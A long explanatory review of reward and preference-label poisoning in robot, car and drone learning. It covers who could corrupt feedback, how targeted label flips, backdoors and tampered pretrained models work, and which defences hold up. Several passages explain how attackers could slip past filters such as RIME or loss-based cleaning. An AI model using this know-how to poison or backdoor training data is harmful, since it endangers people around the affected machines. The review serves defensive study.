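The method also limits what false labels alone can do. The model learns by imitating recorded actions, so the labels mostly determine which of those actions it favours. As with offline agents, it is hard to teach it a dangerous movement that no robot or operator has made. The company retrains from the same pretrained model in every round, so deleting the false labels and retraining should remove their effect. If nobody notices them, they stay in the dataset and influence every later round.

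These robots have worked outside the laboratory. One made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours, and a factory packaged products in boxes the robots had made.

### Cars that learn from an automated judge

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's system has three main parts. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates virtual traffic, and the Critic evaluates the driving, unlike the critic in a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which estimates future return. The Simulator and the Critic together train the Driver, which practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The Critic also searches recordings of real journeys for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as new training data.

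A corrupted Critic could therefore affect both kinds of training. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic evaluates safety, obedience to traffic law, how smoothly a car turns and how comfortable its braking feels. The comfort judgements are probably easier to corrupt unnoticed, because a program can check whether a simulated car hit something but no simple measurement shows whether a turn felt smooth.

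Waymo builds the Driver, the simulator and the Critic from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If someone tampered with that model before Waymo adapted it, all three could inherit the same fault. Waymo argues that it needs a strong Critic so that the Driver isn't "grading its own homework", but their shared origin makes the two less independent than that suggests. The Foundation Model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo uses for checks that don't depend only on the network's internal representations.

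Waymo doesn't explain in either post who labels the Critic's training data. Riders and local communities contribute feedback, but Waymo describes using it to find driving that needs improvement. A dishonest complaint might waste an engineer's time, but would have to pass through several more steps before affecting a reward.

### Drones

The evidence for drones is thinner. Fan and colleagues' drones flew only in simulation, and the attackers altered their observations rather than their rewards. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich that beat human champions in 2023, learned in simulation from a reward that its engineers had written by hand. Because that reward did not depend on annotators, an attacker would have had to change the code or the simulator. The label-flipping results would matter for a drone whose reward was learned from people's judgements, such as how close it should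 fly to bystanders.

### When another model writes the labels

Some researchers replace most of the human annotators with a vision-language model. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses one that measures how well an image matches a sentence such as "open the door". The model scores every image in two clips of a simulated robot arm, and the clip with the higher total is labelled as the better one. This method needed about half as many human labels as earlier methods.

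A filter modelled on RIME's uses the reward model's predictions to keep or reverse labels, and people relabel a random sample of those it can't classify. This should catch scattered mistakes, but it could miss a consistent one. If the labelling model always favours one kind of bad movement, the reward model may learn the same preference from the early labels. Later false labels will then agree with its predictions, so the filter will keep them and no person will check them.

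Even without an attacker, up to 40% of these labels can be wrong, according to *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own test, with a simulated arm that had to open a drawer, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 36.4% of the labels wrong. An agent trained on its labels succeeded about 20% of the time. On two other tasks, hammering and pressing a button, the error rate reached 50%, no better than chance.

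Those figures come from one old model on three simulated tasks, so they are weak evidence about current models. Error rates also varied widely between models in Li and colleagues' CartPole test, so a developer would have to measure the rate for its own robot and labelling model.

These errors can also hide an attack, as contradictory human labels do. If a labelling model is wrong 36.4% of the time, an audit of 1,000 labels should find about 364 errors. Chance alone would often move that number by 15 in either direction, so ten deliberate flips would not stand out.

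### Who could reach the feedback?

**Hired annotators** are the main attackers Wu and colleagues have in mind. To show how few it might take, they cite an open dataset of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs used to make language models safer. Only 70 people annotated it, about 4,700 pairs each, so four dishonest annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of the data.

The example involves text, not clips of robots, and access to 6% of the labels gives an attacker less power than choosing which 6% to flip. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 comparisons involve the target. If the owner assigned the work at random, four annotators out of 70 would receive fewer than one of those ten on average, with about a 56% chance of receiving none. They would do much better on a repetitive dataset, where many comparisons resemble the target.

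Robot datasets can be so small that one person labels everything. The comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for the MuJoCo tasks would take one person less than an hour. A developer who hires one contractor for that job gives them control of the whole reward, although one contractor is easier to vet than 70 strangers.

Users could corrupt the learned reward when machines adapt to their tastes. Kim and colleagues intend their method for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, but they tested it only in simulation. Users mark movements as good or bad, and the software sorts people with similar tastes into groups, each with its own reward model and policy. It uses groups partly because a developer can't easily validate a separate policy for every customer. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation.

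When a group of users shares a policy, one dishonest user's false labels affect everyone in the group, whereas with separate policies they would spoil only that user's own device. The method also gives each user a small influence on the other groups' reward models, to stabilise training. But one person's labels count for less in a large group, and the developer has fewer policies to test.

Suppliers can affect many developers at once. Physical Intelligence built its value function on Gemma 3, a model that Google publishes for others to use. Amin and colleagues report no problem with it, but a hidden fault in such a model could reach every robot company that builds on it. The same applies to a pretrained reward model, a vision-language model that writes labels, or a simulator like the one in the Daze attack. Further training on the developer's own data might weaken the fault, but isn't guaranteed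 to.

**Insiders** have the most control, because an employee with access to the training code could change the reward itself. For example, if the robot arms' penalty for failure were set to zero, dropping the coffee after 20 seconds would score better (a return of about −1,000) than serving it after 100 seconds (about −5,000). The company would soon notice a robot that always failed, so a careful insider would instead alter the labels for one rare situation or add a few bad corrections.

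An attacker could try most of these attacks without breaking into a computer, but it's unclear how practical they are. Wu and colleagues call the practical exploitation of poisoning attacks an open research question. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues demonstrated backdoor attacks on physical robots, as did Huang, Ye and colleagues, but both groups corrupted their own systems. A shortage of public cases wouldn't be very reassuring, because corrupted training can look like ordinary bad training and a company that discovered sabotage might not announce it.

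### Between a simulated failure and an accident

A corrupted Hopper falls over because the policy's commands go straight to its motors. A car or a factory robot usually has to pass several checks first, and Waymo's published process includes most of them.

Waymo (2026) reports that its new software drives billions of miles in simulation before it meets the same situations on public roads, and that the company also validates its system on closed courses. It releases an improved Driver only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework, whose criteria it published in *Safe to deploy* (2025). On the road, a separate layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

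These checks would probably stop the crudest results of reward poisoning. A car that had learned to speed would fail in simulation, and the onboard layer could reject its plans. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is good evidence that its process handles ordinary faults, but a deliberate attack is harder to stop because the attacker can target whatever the checks miss.

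Test drives can miss rare faults, just as ordinary evaluation misses hidden triggers. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week would probably encounter a once-in-a-million-miles fault within days, but with passengers on board. It might never encounter a backdoor's trigger.

*Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI for machines that act in the physical world, warns that a policy can exploit errors in a learned simulator and get inflated estimates of return. It concludes that such simulators can't replace physical measurements, low-level controllers or independent safety mechanisms. It also recommends that developers report safety incidents and human interventions alongside success rates, which would expose some cases where a policy is unsafe even though its return looks fine.

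*Safety layers* enforce only the limits that their designers included. A speed limit would block the speeding attack that seems easiest in MuJoCo, but it wouldn't stop a car from forcing its way through junctions within that limit unless another rule covered that behaviour. The layer also needs a safe alternative action, and an abrupt stop on a motorway can be dangerous. Waymo calls its safety layer AI-based and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so the layer's own training also needs protection.

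Other companies, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, are moving towards a single network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The article quotes a Waymo executive who says pure systems of this kind don't meet Waymo's safety bar. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, because stricter standards would favour the company with the longest record. The danger from reward poisoning depends mainly on whether anything independent checks the network's output before the car moves.

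*Staged release*, in which a few machines get new software first, limits the damage from faults that show up quickly. It does less against an attack like Yu, Kang and Zhang's, in which the agent behaves normally until it starts to learn from real experience. Developers who collect experience in batches and retrain between them, as Physical Intelligence does, at least have a fixed policy to test after every update.

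Gathering feedback in-house keeps out anonymous annotators, but it does not protect against insiders or pretrained models from outside. It also means the same small group may write the labels and decide whether the finished machine behaves well. If their judgement is wrong or dishonest, the same error will affect both training and testing.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It is voluntary guidance that gives developers a common vocabulary, and it divides poisoning into four main types, which fit the attacks on learned rewards fairly well:

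- Availability poisoning degrades a model in general, as Xu and colleagues' penalties did to Hopper.
- Targeted poisoning changes a model's output in a few chosen cases, as Wu and colleagues' promotion attacks did.
- Backdoor poisoning covers trigger attacks such as *TrojDRL*.
- Model poisoning covers the false critic parameters that a malicious agent sent to its teammates.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and creates legal duties. Article 15, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. False preference labels appear to count as manipulated training data, and a doctored reward model as a manipulated pretrained component. The article doesn't set a particular test or a maximum share of bad labels.

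These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A developer that follows those standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

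Which machines the duties will cover is less obvious than the dates:

| High-risk AI in | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and toys | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, which includes many industrial robots | Published accounts conflict | 2 August 2028, if it applies |
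| Cars and civil drones | No, the EU has to take it into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules | Depends on those rules |
| Systems solely for military use | No | None |

National Law Review lists machinery among the products with the August 2028 deadline, but Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendment took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Mondaq's account is probably right because it is more specific, covering the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. If so, what makers of factory robots, driverless cars and delivery drones must do about poisoned feedback will depend mainly on the laws for their own products.

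## Which defences work, and how well?

In published tests on MuJoCo and Atari clips, no defence has consistently stopped an attacker who flips a few well-chosen labels. Several training methods tolerate random labelling errors, and one tolerates an annotator who reverses every answer, but a targeted attacker can answer honestly most of the time. Careful data collection looks more promising because it limits how many labels an attacker can reach.

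### Several votes on every comparison

Wu and colleagues suggest hiring many annotators who each label a small share of the data, asking several people to judge each comparison, and keeping the majority's answer. They didn't test this, but the arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose 6% of votes are malicious, as in their example of four dishonest annotators out of 70, and the owner assigns the work at random. With one label per comparison, the attacker decides 6% of the results. With five votes, the attacker needs at least three of them, and the chance of that is

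10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.002

In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the attacker would control roughly two results instead of 60, and couldn't choose which two. If the five voters for each comparison are always different people, four dishonest annotators out of 70 would hold a majority even less often, about 0.07% of the time.

The protection requires five times as many labels. The 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used in MuJoCo would need 3,500 answers, or three to five hours of work at their annotators' usual speed. The 5,500 comparisons they used on each Atari game would need 23 to 38 hours. An owner with a fixed budget would have to cut the number of different comparisons to a fifth, so the reward model would be trained on less varied data. Three votes per comparison are a compromise that requires fewer labels, and the attacker then wins about 1% of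 the time. An owner could also collect extra votes only for unusual clips, since a few flips do the most damage where few other comparisons contradict them.

The 0.2% figure holds only if honest annotators always agree, which they don't. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites studies in which annotators disagreed about 25% of the time. If their errors are independent, each annotator is wrong about 15% of the time. A majority of five honest annotators would then be wrong on 2.7% of comparisons, and replacing 6% of the votes with malicious ones would raise this to 5.9%. The attack has more effect here because honest mistakes supply some of the wrong votes needed for a majority.

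The calculation also assumes that comparisons are assigned to annotators at random. On a site where workers choose their own tasks, three colluding annotators could pick the same comparison and outvote the other two every time. One person could open many accounts. If malicious accounts cast 30% of the votes, they win about 16% of comparisons, but at 60% they win 68%, so voting then helps the attacker.

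### Cleaning labels after collection

Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against their own flipping attacks on MuJoCo and Atari clips. All three came from research on other kinds of poisoned data.

The *spectral* defence deletes comparisons whose internal representations in the network are outliers. This suits attacks that insert strange inputs, but an attacker who flips labels leaves the clips unchanged, so the poisoned comparisons contain ordinary footage.

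The *loss* defence trains a reward model, deletes the labels the model fits worst, and trains again. In the tests, it deleted 1.5 times as many labels as the attacker was allowed to flip (about 187 for 125 flips), but a real owner wouldn't know the size of the attack.

The loss defence can also delete honest labels. In the earlier example, the target lost nine of its ten comparisons under honest labelling, and the attacker flipped eight of those. The poisoned model gives the target a 90% chance of winning, so each false label has a loss of only 0.11, while the one remaining honest defeat has a loss of 2.3. The filter would therefore delete that defeat and keep the false labels.

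*ALIBI* adds random noise to every label, then estimates how likely each answer is to have been the original one. The reward model trains on these probabilities instead of certainties, which limits the influence of any single label. If every recorded answer is given an 80% probability of being the original, the target's poisoned score gap in the same example shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, so the target remains ahead. Honest labels also lose some of their influence.

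ALIBI was the most effective of the three defences in the MuJoCo control tasks. It weakened the attacks considerably in Hopper and Walker2d but not in Reacher, while the spectral and loss defences had little effect in most cases. When the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, the attacks stayed fairly successful against all three. On Atari, the loss defence did about as well as ALIBI in most cases, the spectral defence was generally ineffective, and none of them helped much when 10% of the labels were flipped.

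ALIBI's effect varied widely across the other datasets. On product reviews with 10% of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion attacks to about 40%. On the language-model dataset, where many answers are identical, it had no effect even when the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels.

These tests probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker chose which labels to flip without accounting for the defence. They also measure only how the reward model ranks the target, so they don't show whether an agent trained after the cleaning would behave better.

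### Training methods built for bad labels

Robotics researchers have mostly studied how to train an agent when many labels are wrong by accident, not through an attack. *RIME* (2024) is the usual point of comparison. It checks each label against the reward model's current prediction. Suppose the model gives clip A a 95% chance of beating clip B. On the scale that RIME uses, a label for A differs from that prediction by 0.05 and a label for B by 3.0. RIME trains on labels below a lower threshold, reverses those above an upper threshold, and ignores the rest.

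The check works only if the reward model is already fairly good, so RIME also gives the model a better starting point before the labels arrive. In tests with 10% and 30% of labels wrong, this warm start was crucial on a walking task with few labels. Reversing the most suspicious labels always helped somewhat. But the filter accepts labels that agree with the model, and Li and colleagues exploited this weakness.

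*TREND*, by Huang and colleagues, reduces this circularity by training three reward models at once. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the data in a different order. In each batch, each model picks the 60% of labels that it fits best and passes them to the next model. One model's mistakes are therefore less likely to reinforce themselves. The agent also receives one to three expert demonstrations of the task. It starts by imitating them, and they make up between a quarter and a half of its later training data.

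The researchers flipped 20% to 40% of the labels at random in three robot-arm tasks. With 40% wrong, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three. Tests on the button-pressing task show how much each part contributed:

| Training method, with 40% of labels wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard preference-based training | 0% |
| Three models choosing labels for each other | About 40% |
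| Three models and one demonstration | About 90% |

Adding a demonstration to the standard method avoided total failure but didn't produce a good agent. On the hammering task, the selection raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%.

TREND also helped when a vision-language model wrote the labels. It raised the success rate on the drawer-opening task from 20% to about 90%, while adding one demonstration without the filter raised it only to about 40%. TREND struggled like the other methods on the hammering and button-pressing tasks, where up to half of those labels were wrong, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information for a filter to recover.

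Huang and colleagues didn't test a deliberate attack. All three models learn from the same dataset, so they would probably all fit a cluster of consistent false labels about one rare behaviour well and pass those labels on. The demonstrations are useful against an attack on the labels because they are a separate source of information that a dishonest annotator can't alter, though a dishonest demonstrator could corrupt them.

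SARA, a method by Rajaram and colleagues, drops the pairs and puts every clip that won a comparison in one set and every clip that lost in another. A neural network learns to summarise a set of clips as a list of numbers, so that two random halves of the winning set get similar summaries, and winners and losers get different ones. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the winners' summary. A few mislabelled clips shouldn't change that summary much, because it reflects what most of the winners have in common.

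SARA was tested on agents that learned offline, using 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per dataset, with some of the labels flipped at random. The table compares it with Preference Transformer, a reward model that uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Each cell gives SARA's average score over eight runs and then Preference Transformer's, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Data | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
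|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 84.7 / 74.5 | 83.7 / 86.3 | 82.9 / 49.8 | 65.8 / 58.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 80.5 / 89.6 | 85.0 / 78.5 | 85.2 / 68.1 | 83.4 / 53.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 78.2 / 74.4 | 78.2 / 74.6 | 76.3 / 71.7 | 68.3 / 61.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.4 / 109.7 | 108.7 / 109.9 | 108.4 / 109.4 | 109.0 / 93.7 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, mixed data | 50.5 / 53.3 | 50.3 / 53.4 | 49.0 / 44.7 | 42.7 / 49.5 |

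SARA's scores were steadier, and averaged over the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate, it beat Preference Transformer by 5.5 points. The statistical test for that result treats the 24 combinations as independent, although each dataset appears in four of them. Scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 48 points on Hopper medium-expert with no flips.

The scores are also weaker evidence of reward quality than they seem. On Hopper medium-replay with 40% of labels flipped, the correlation between SARA's rewards and the true ones was only 0.02, yet the agent scored 65.8. The recorded data probably protected it, as they protected offline agents in other experiments. An agent that explored freely with the same rewards might do much worse.

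In principle, SARA should resist attacks that promote a rare clip, because eight target-like clips among 1,000 winners would barely change the summary. For the same reason, it might undervalue behaviour that is rare but good. Rajaram and colleagues tested only random flips, so neither prediction has been checked.

### Learning which annotators to trust

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, did test a deliberate liar. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a trust value α for each annotator at the same time as the reward model. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers clip x to clip y is

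1 / (1 + exp(−α × [R(x) − R(y)]))

If x scores 1 higher than y, an annotator with an α of 1 should choose x 73% of the time, one with an α of 0 should choose at random, and one with an α of −1 should choose x 27% of the time. The model therefore treats a vote for y from the annotator with an α of −1 as evidence for x, which makes an annotator who always lies as informative as one who always tells the truth.

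Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the equation's predictions unchanged, so the model can't distinguish three honest annotators and one liar from three liars and one honest annotator using the labels alone. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start the reward model at zero for every clip and trust all annotators equally. The first training step then follows the majority, and later steps reinforce that choice.

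In simulations with three honest annotators and one liar, this method picked the correct direction in all 200 runs, while a reward model with large random starting values did so in 36%. With one honest annotator and three liars, it was wrong every time. In a wider test with ten annotators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when honest annotators outnumbered liars. Like majority voting, the method needs an honest majority, but it doesn't need several people to judge the same comparison.

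In the next experiment, agents learned from four simulated annotators, one of whom reversed every answer. On Sweep Into, a robot-arm task, the TriTrust agent succeeded about 85% of the time, against 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. The standard method's success rate stayed near zero, and RIME's was about half of TriTrust's. On a running task with the same simulated cheetah as HalfCheetah, TriTrust scored about 800, while RIME, the best of the other preference-based methods, scored at most 570.

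With five annotators and only 500 labels, a liar was more useful than a random guesser. A walking agent scored 533 with two honest annotators, two guessers and a liar, but 263 when a third guesser replaced the liar. Annotators who lied only some of the time received trust values near zero or slightly positive, so the method reduced their influence but did not reverse their answers.

TriTrust would give high trust to an annotator who used the attack that Wu and colleagues studied. Someone who lies on eight carefully chosen labels and answers 92 others honestly is right 92% of the time, which is better than an honest annotator who errs on 15%. TriTrust uses one trust value for everything an annotator does, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest letting trust vary with the situation. Any such method would also have to avoid lowering trust in people with unusual but sincere tastes, because a consistent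 minority view looks the same as consistent lying.

No study has tested a training method against targeted flips and then measured the trained robot's behaviour. Wu and colleagues used targeted flips in MuJoCo and Atari but evaluated only the reward model. Hosseini and colleagues trained agents, but their attacker had no particular target. The tests of TREND and SARA used random errors or a labelling model's own mistakes. These studies scored their defences by ranking, return or success rate, and none counted safety violations.

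### Defences with a proof

An experiment can show that a defence stopped the attacks the researchers tried. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind if its assumptions hold, but in this field those assumptions usually don't come close to describing a MuJoCo robot.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a fixed margin. In the earlier one-state task, the best action earns 1.0 and the attacker's target action earns 0.4. To put the target ahead by 0.1 with the smallest change, the attacker lowers the best action's reward to 0.65 and raises the target's to 0.75. An undefended agent then picks the target and earns a true reward of 0.4.

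Designers who know that the margin is 0.1 can recognise that exact gap as suspicious. The true rewards might be 0.65 and 0.75, or 0.65 + x and 0.75 − x for any positive x. The policy with the best worst case chooses each action half the time and earns 0.70 whatever x is, compared with 1.0 for the best action. In the paper's own example, a chain of four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34.

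The defended policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least as high as its score on the poisoned rewards. This guarantee applies only to tasks with finitely many states and actions, and only if the attacker behaves as the theory assumes. In the one-state task, an attacker who overshoots and creates a gap of 0.2 would escape a defence set to detect a gap of 0.1. Designers who don't know the margin can use a version that treats every gap up to a chosen limit as suspicious, but a high limit makes the agent hedge more often when nobody has attacked it.

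*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) deals with flipped labels instead. After each episode, an annotator compares the agent's trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, and an attacker may flip at most C of the K answers. The agent maximises its average return over its worst episodes, such as the worst 5%, which is closer to what a safety engineer cares about than the average over all episodes.

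The defence gives less weight to comparisons in situations that the reward model knows little about, and fixes the weight before the answer arrives. This limits an attacker exactly where a few flips do most damage. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret is at most about

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC / (κα)

where d is the number of features in the reward, α is the fraction of episodes that count as the worst, and κ measures how strongly answers depend on the reward gap. The second term is the cost of the attack.

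Suppose d is 10, κ is 0.2, α is 0.05 and there are 100,000 episodes, each with a total reward between −1 and 1. Ten flips add about 0.1 to the bound on average loss per episode. A thousand flips, or 1% of the answers, add 10, which is more than the agent could lose in an episode, so the bound no longer offers protection. The risk-sensitive goal causes much of this, because an error in the worst 5% of episodes counts up to 20 times as much. With an ordinary average (α = 1), a thousand flips add 0.5.

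The bound also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the designers know an upper limit on C. The environment must either be fully known or have a small list of states. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method consistently had lower regret than a robust version without the weighting.

After studying attacks on direct preference optimisation (DPO), Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). For the simple policies they analyse, the maximum effect of flipping a comparison's label depends on how different its two answers are, and a defender can calculate it without knowing which label is correct. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify which labels are false. A softer version gives those comparisons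 less weight instead.

Suppose an attacker can flip ten of 1,000 comparisons, and the ten most influential have an effect of 1.5 each and the rest at most 0.5. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the slope of the training loss by up to 15/1,000, or 0.015. Trimming those ten influential comparisons limits the shift from ten flips to 5/990, or about 0.005. But deleting honest comparisons also shifts the slope, and the paper's general upper limit on both effects together is 0.025, higher than the undefended figure. Trimming is therefore worthwhile only if the deleted comparisons broadly agree with those that remain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank defences, and they found hard trimming most useful when the attacker had flipped the high-impact comparisons. They tested it on text preferences using DPO, which has no separate reward model, so the result doesn't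 transfer directly to robots.

*COPA* (2022) protects agents that learn offline, and its tests include Atari games and highway driving. It divides the recorded episodes into many groups, trains a separate policy on each, and lets the policies vote on every action. Each corrupted episode falls into one group, so it can change only one vote. If 700 of 1,000 policies vote to brake and 300 to accelerate, an attacker needs at least 200 corrupted episodes to overturn the decision. The method can also certify a minimum total reward for a given number of corrupted episodes.

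This guarantee covers both poisoned rewards and poisoned states, however the attacker chooses them. But it certifies only that corrupted data wouldn't change the outcome, not that the chosen action is safe. Each policy also learns from a small part of the data, so the group may perform worse than one policy trained on all of it. Voting suits tasks with a short list of actions, but a Hopper's motor torques can take any value, so two policies rarely choose the same one.

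### When someone alters the rewards directly

Owners have simpler defences when an attacker changes reward values rather than labels. If genuine rewards in Hopper run from about 0 to 6, limiting every reward to that range removes most of the effect of a 25-point penalty. In the earlier example, an attacker who replaced a reward of 1 with −1,000 once in a hundred steps pulled the average down to about −9. Raising every negative reward to 0 would keep the average at 0.99. An attacker can avoid this defence by staying within the normal range, as one backdoor attack did, but then has to change many more rewards.

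In MuJoCo, the owner can recompute rewards from the stored positions and torques and look for mismatches. PEBBLE routinely recalculates stored rewards, which overwrites any edits to them. Neither method helps if the reward model itself is corrupt.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer agent against attackers that corrupt the record of rewards it uses to work out each new task. Each training task has its own attacker, which learns to make the agent earn less by replacing a fraction of the rewards and is penalised for exceeding its corruption budget. The agent trains at the same time to pick the best action from the corrupted record. In simple one-state tasks with a learned attacker, the agent outperformed established algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards. It also coped with attackers that adapted to its behaviour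 and with some multi-state tasks.

The training requires clean tasks in which the designers know the best action and can tell the agent what it should have done. The attacker interferes only after training. With a corrupted reward model, by contrast, the attack happens during training, and the designers use preference labels because they have no reliable reward. The same idea could still help a developer who has accurate rewards in a simulator and worries about false ones on the real machine.

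### Checking the behaviour itself

Training pushes an agent towards behaviour its reward model overrates, so watching the trained agent is a good way to find the model's errors. People who played no part in the labelling can compare recordings of the agent with recordings of competent behaviour. If the agent kneels and the reward model scores kneeling above walking, the model is clearly faulty, even if it was 90% accurate on a test set.

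Watching the agent is less useful against demotion, because an agent that has learned to avoid steady hopping won't display it. The owner can instead use the reward model to score a few demonstrations of good behaviour, which they may already have for a method like TREND. If the demonstrations score lower than the agent's mediocre runs, the model has probably learned something false.

People can't watch enough episodes to rule out rare failures. About 300 episodes without a violation are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that violations happen in fewer than 1% of episodes, but showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such episodes. In Hopper, 30,000 full-length episodes contain 67 hours of simulated movement. That is too much to watch, but a program can easily check it if the designers have written down what counts as a violation.

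The written rule can also become part of training. A common method in safe reinforcement learning subtracts the safety cost from the reward, so that the agent trains on

reward − λ × cost

and raises λ for as long as the cost stays above its limit. Suppose a corrupted reward model gives a robot 3 extra points for every step above the speed limit, and each such step adds 1 to the cost. Once λ passes 3, speeding no longer pays. An attacker who makes speeding worth 10 points only makes the algorithm raise λ further. The labels can still make the robot slow or clumsy, but they can't change what the rule counts as speeding.

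A cost limit works only if the cost comes from a source that the attacker can't reach, such as a speed sensor and a few lines of the owner's code. If a network learns the cost from people's labels of safety violations, the attacker can flip those labels too. The limit also doesn't cover dangers that the designers left out, and corrupted feedback could still teach a robot to commit as many violations as the limit allows, such as 25 per episode.
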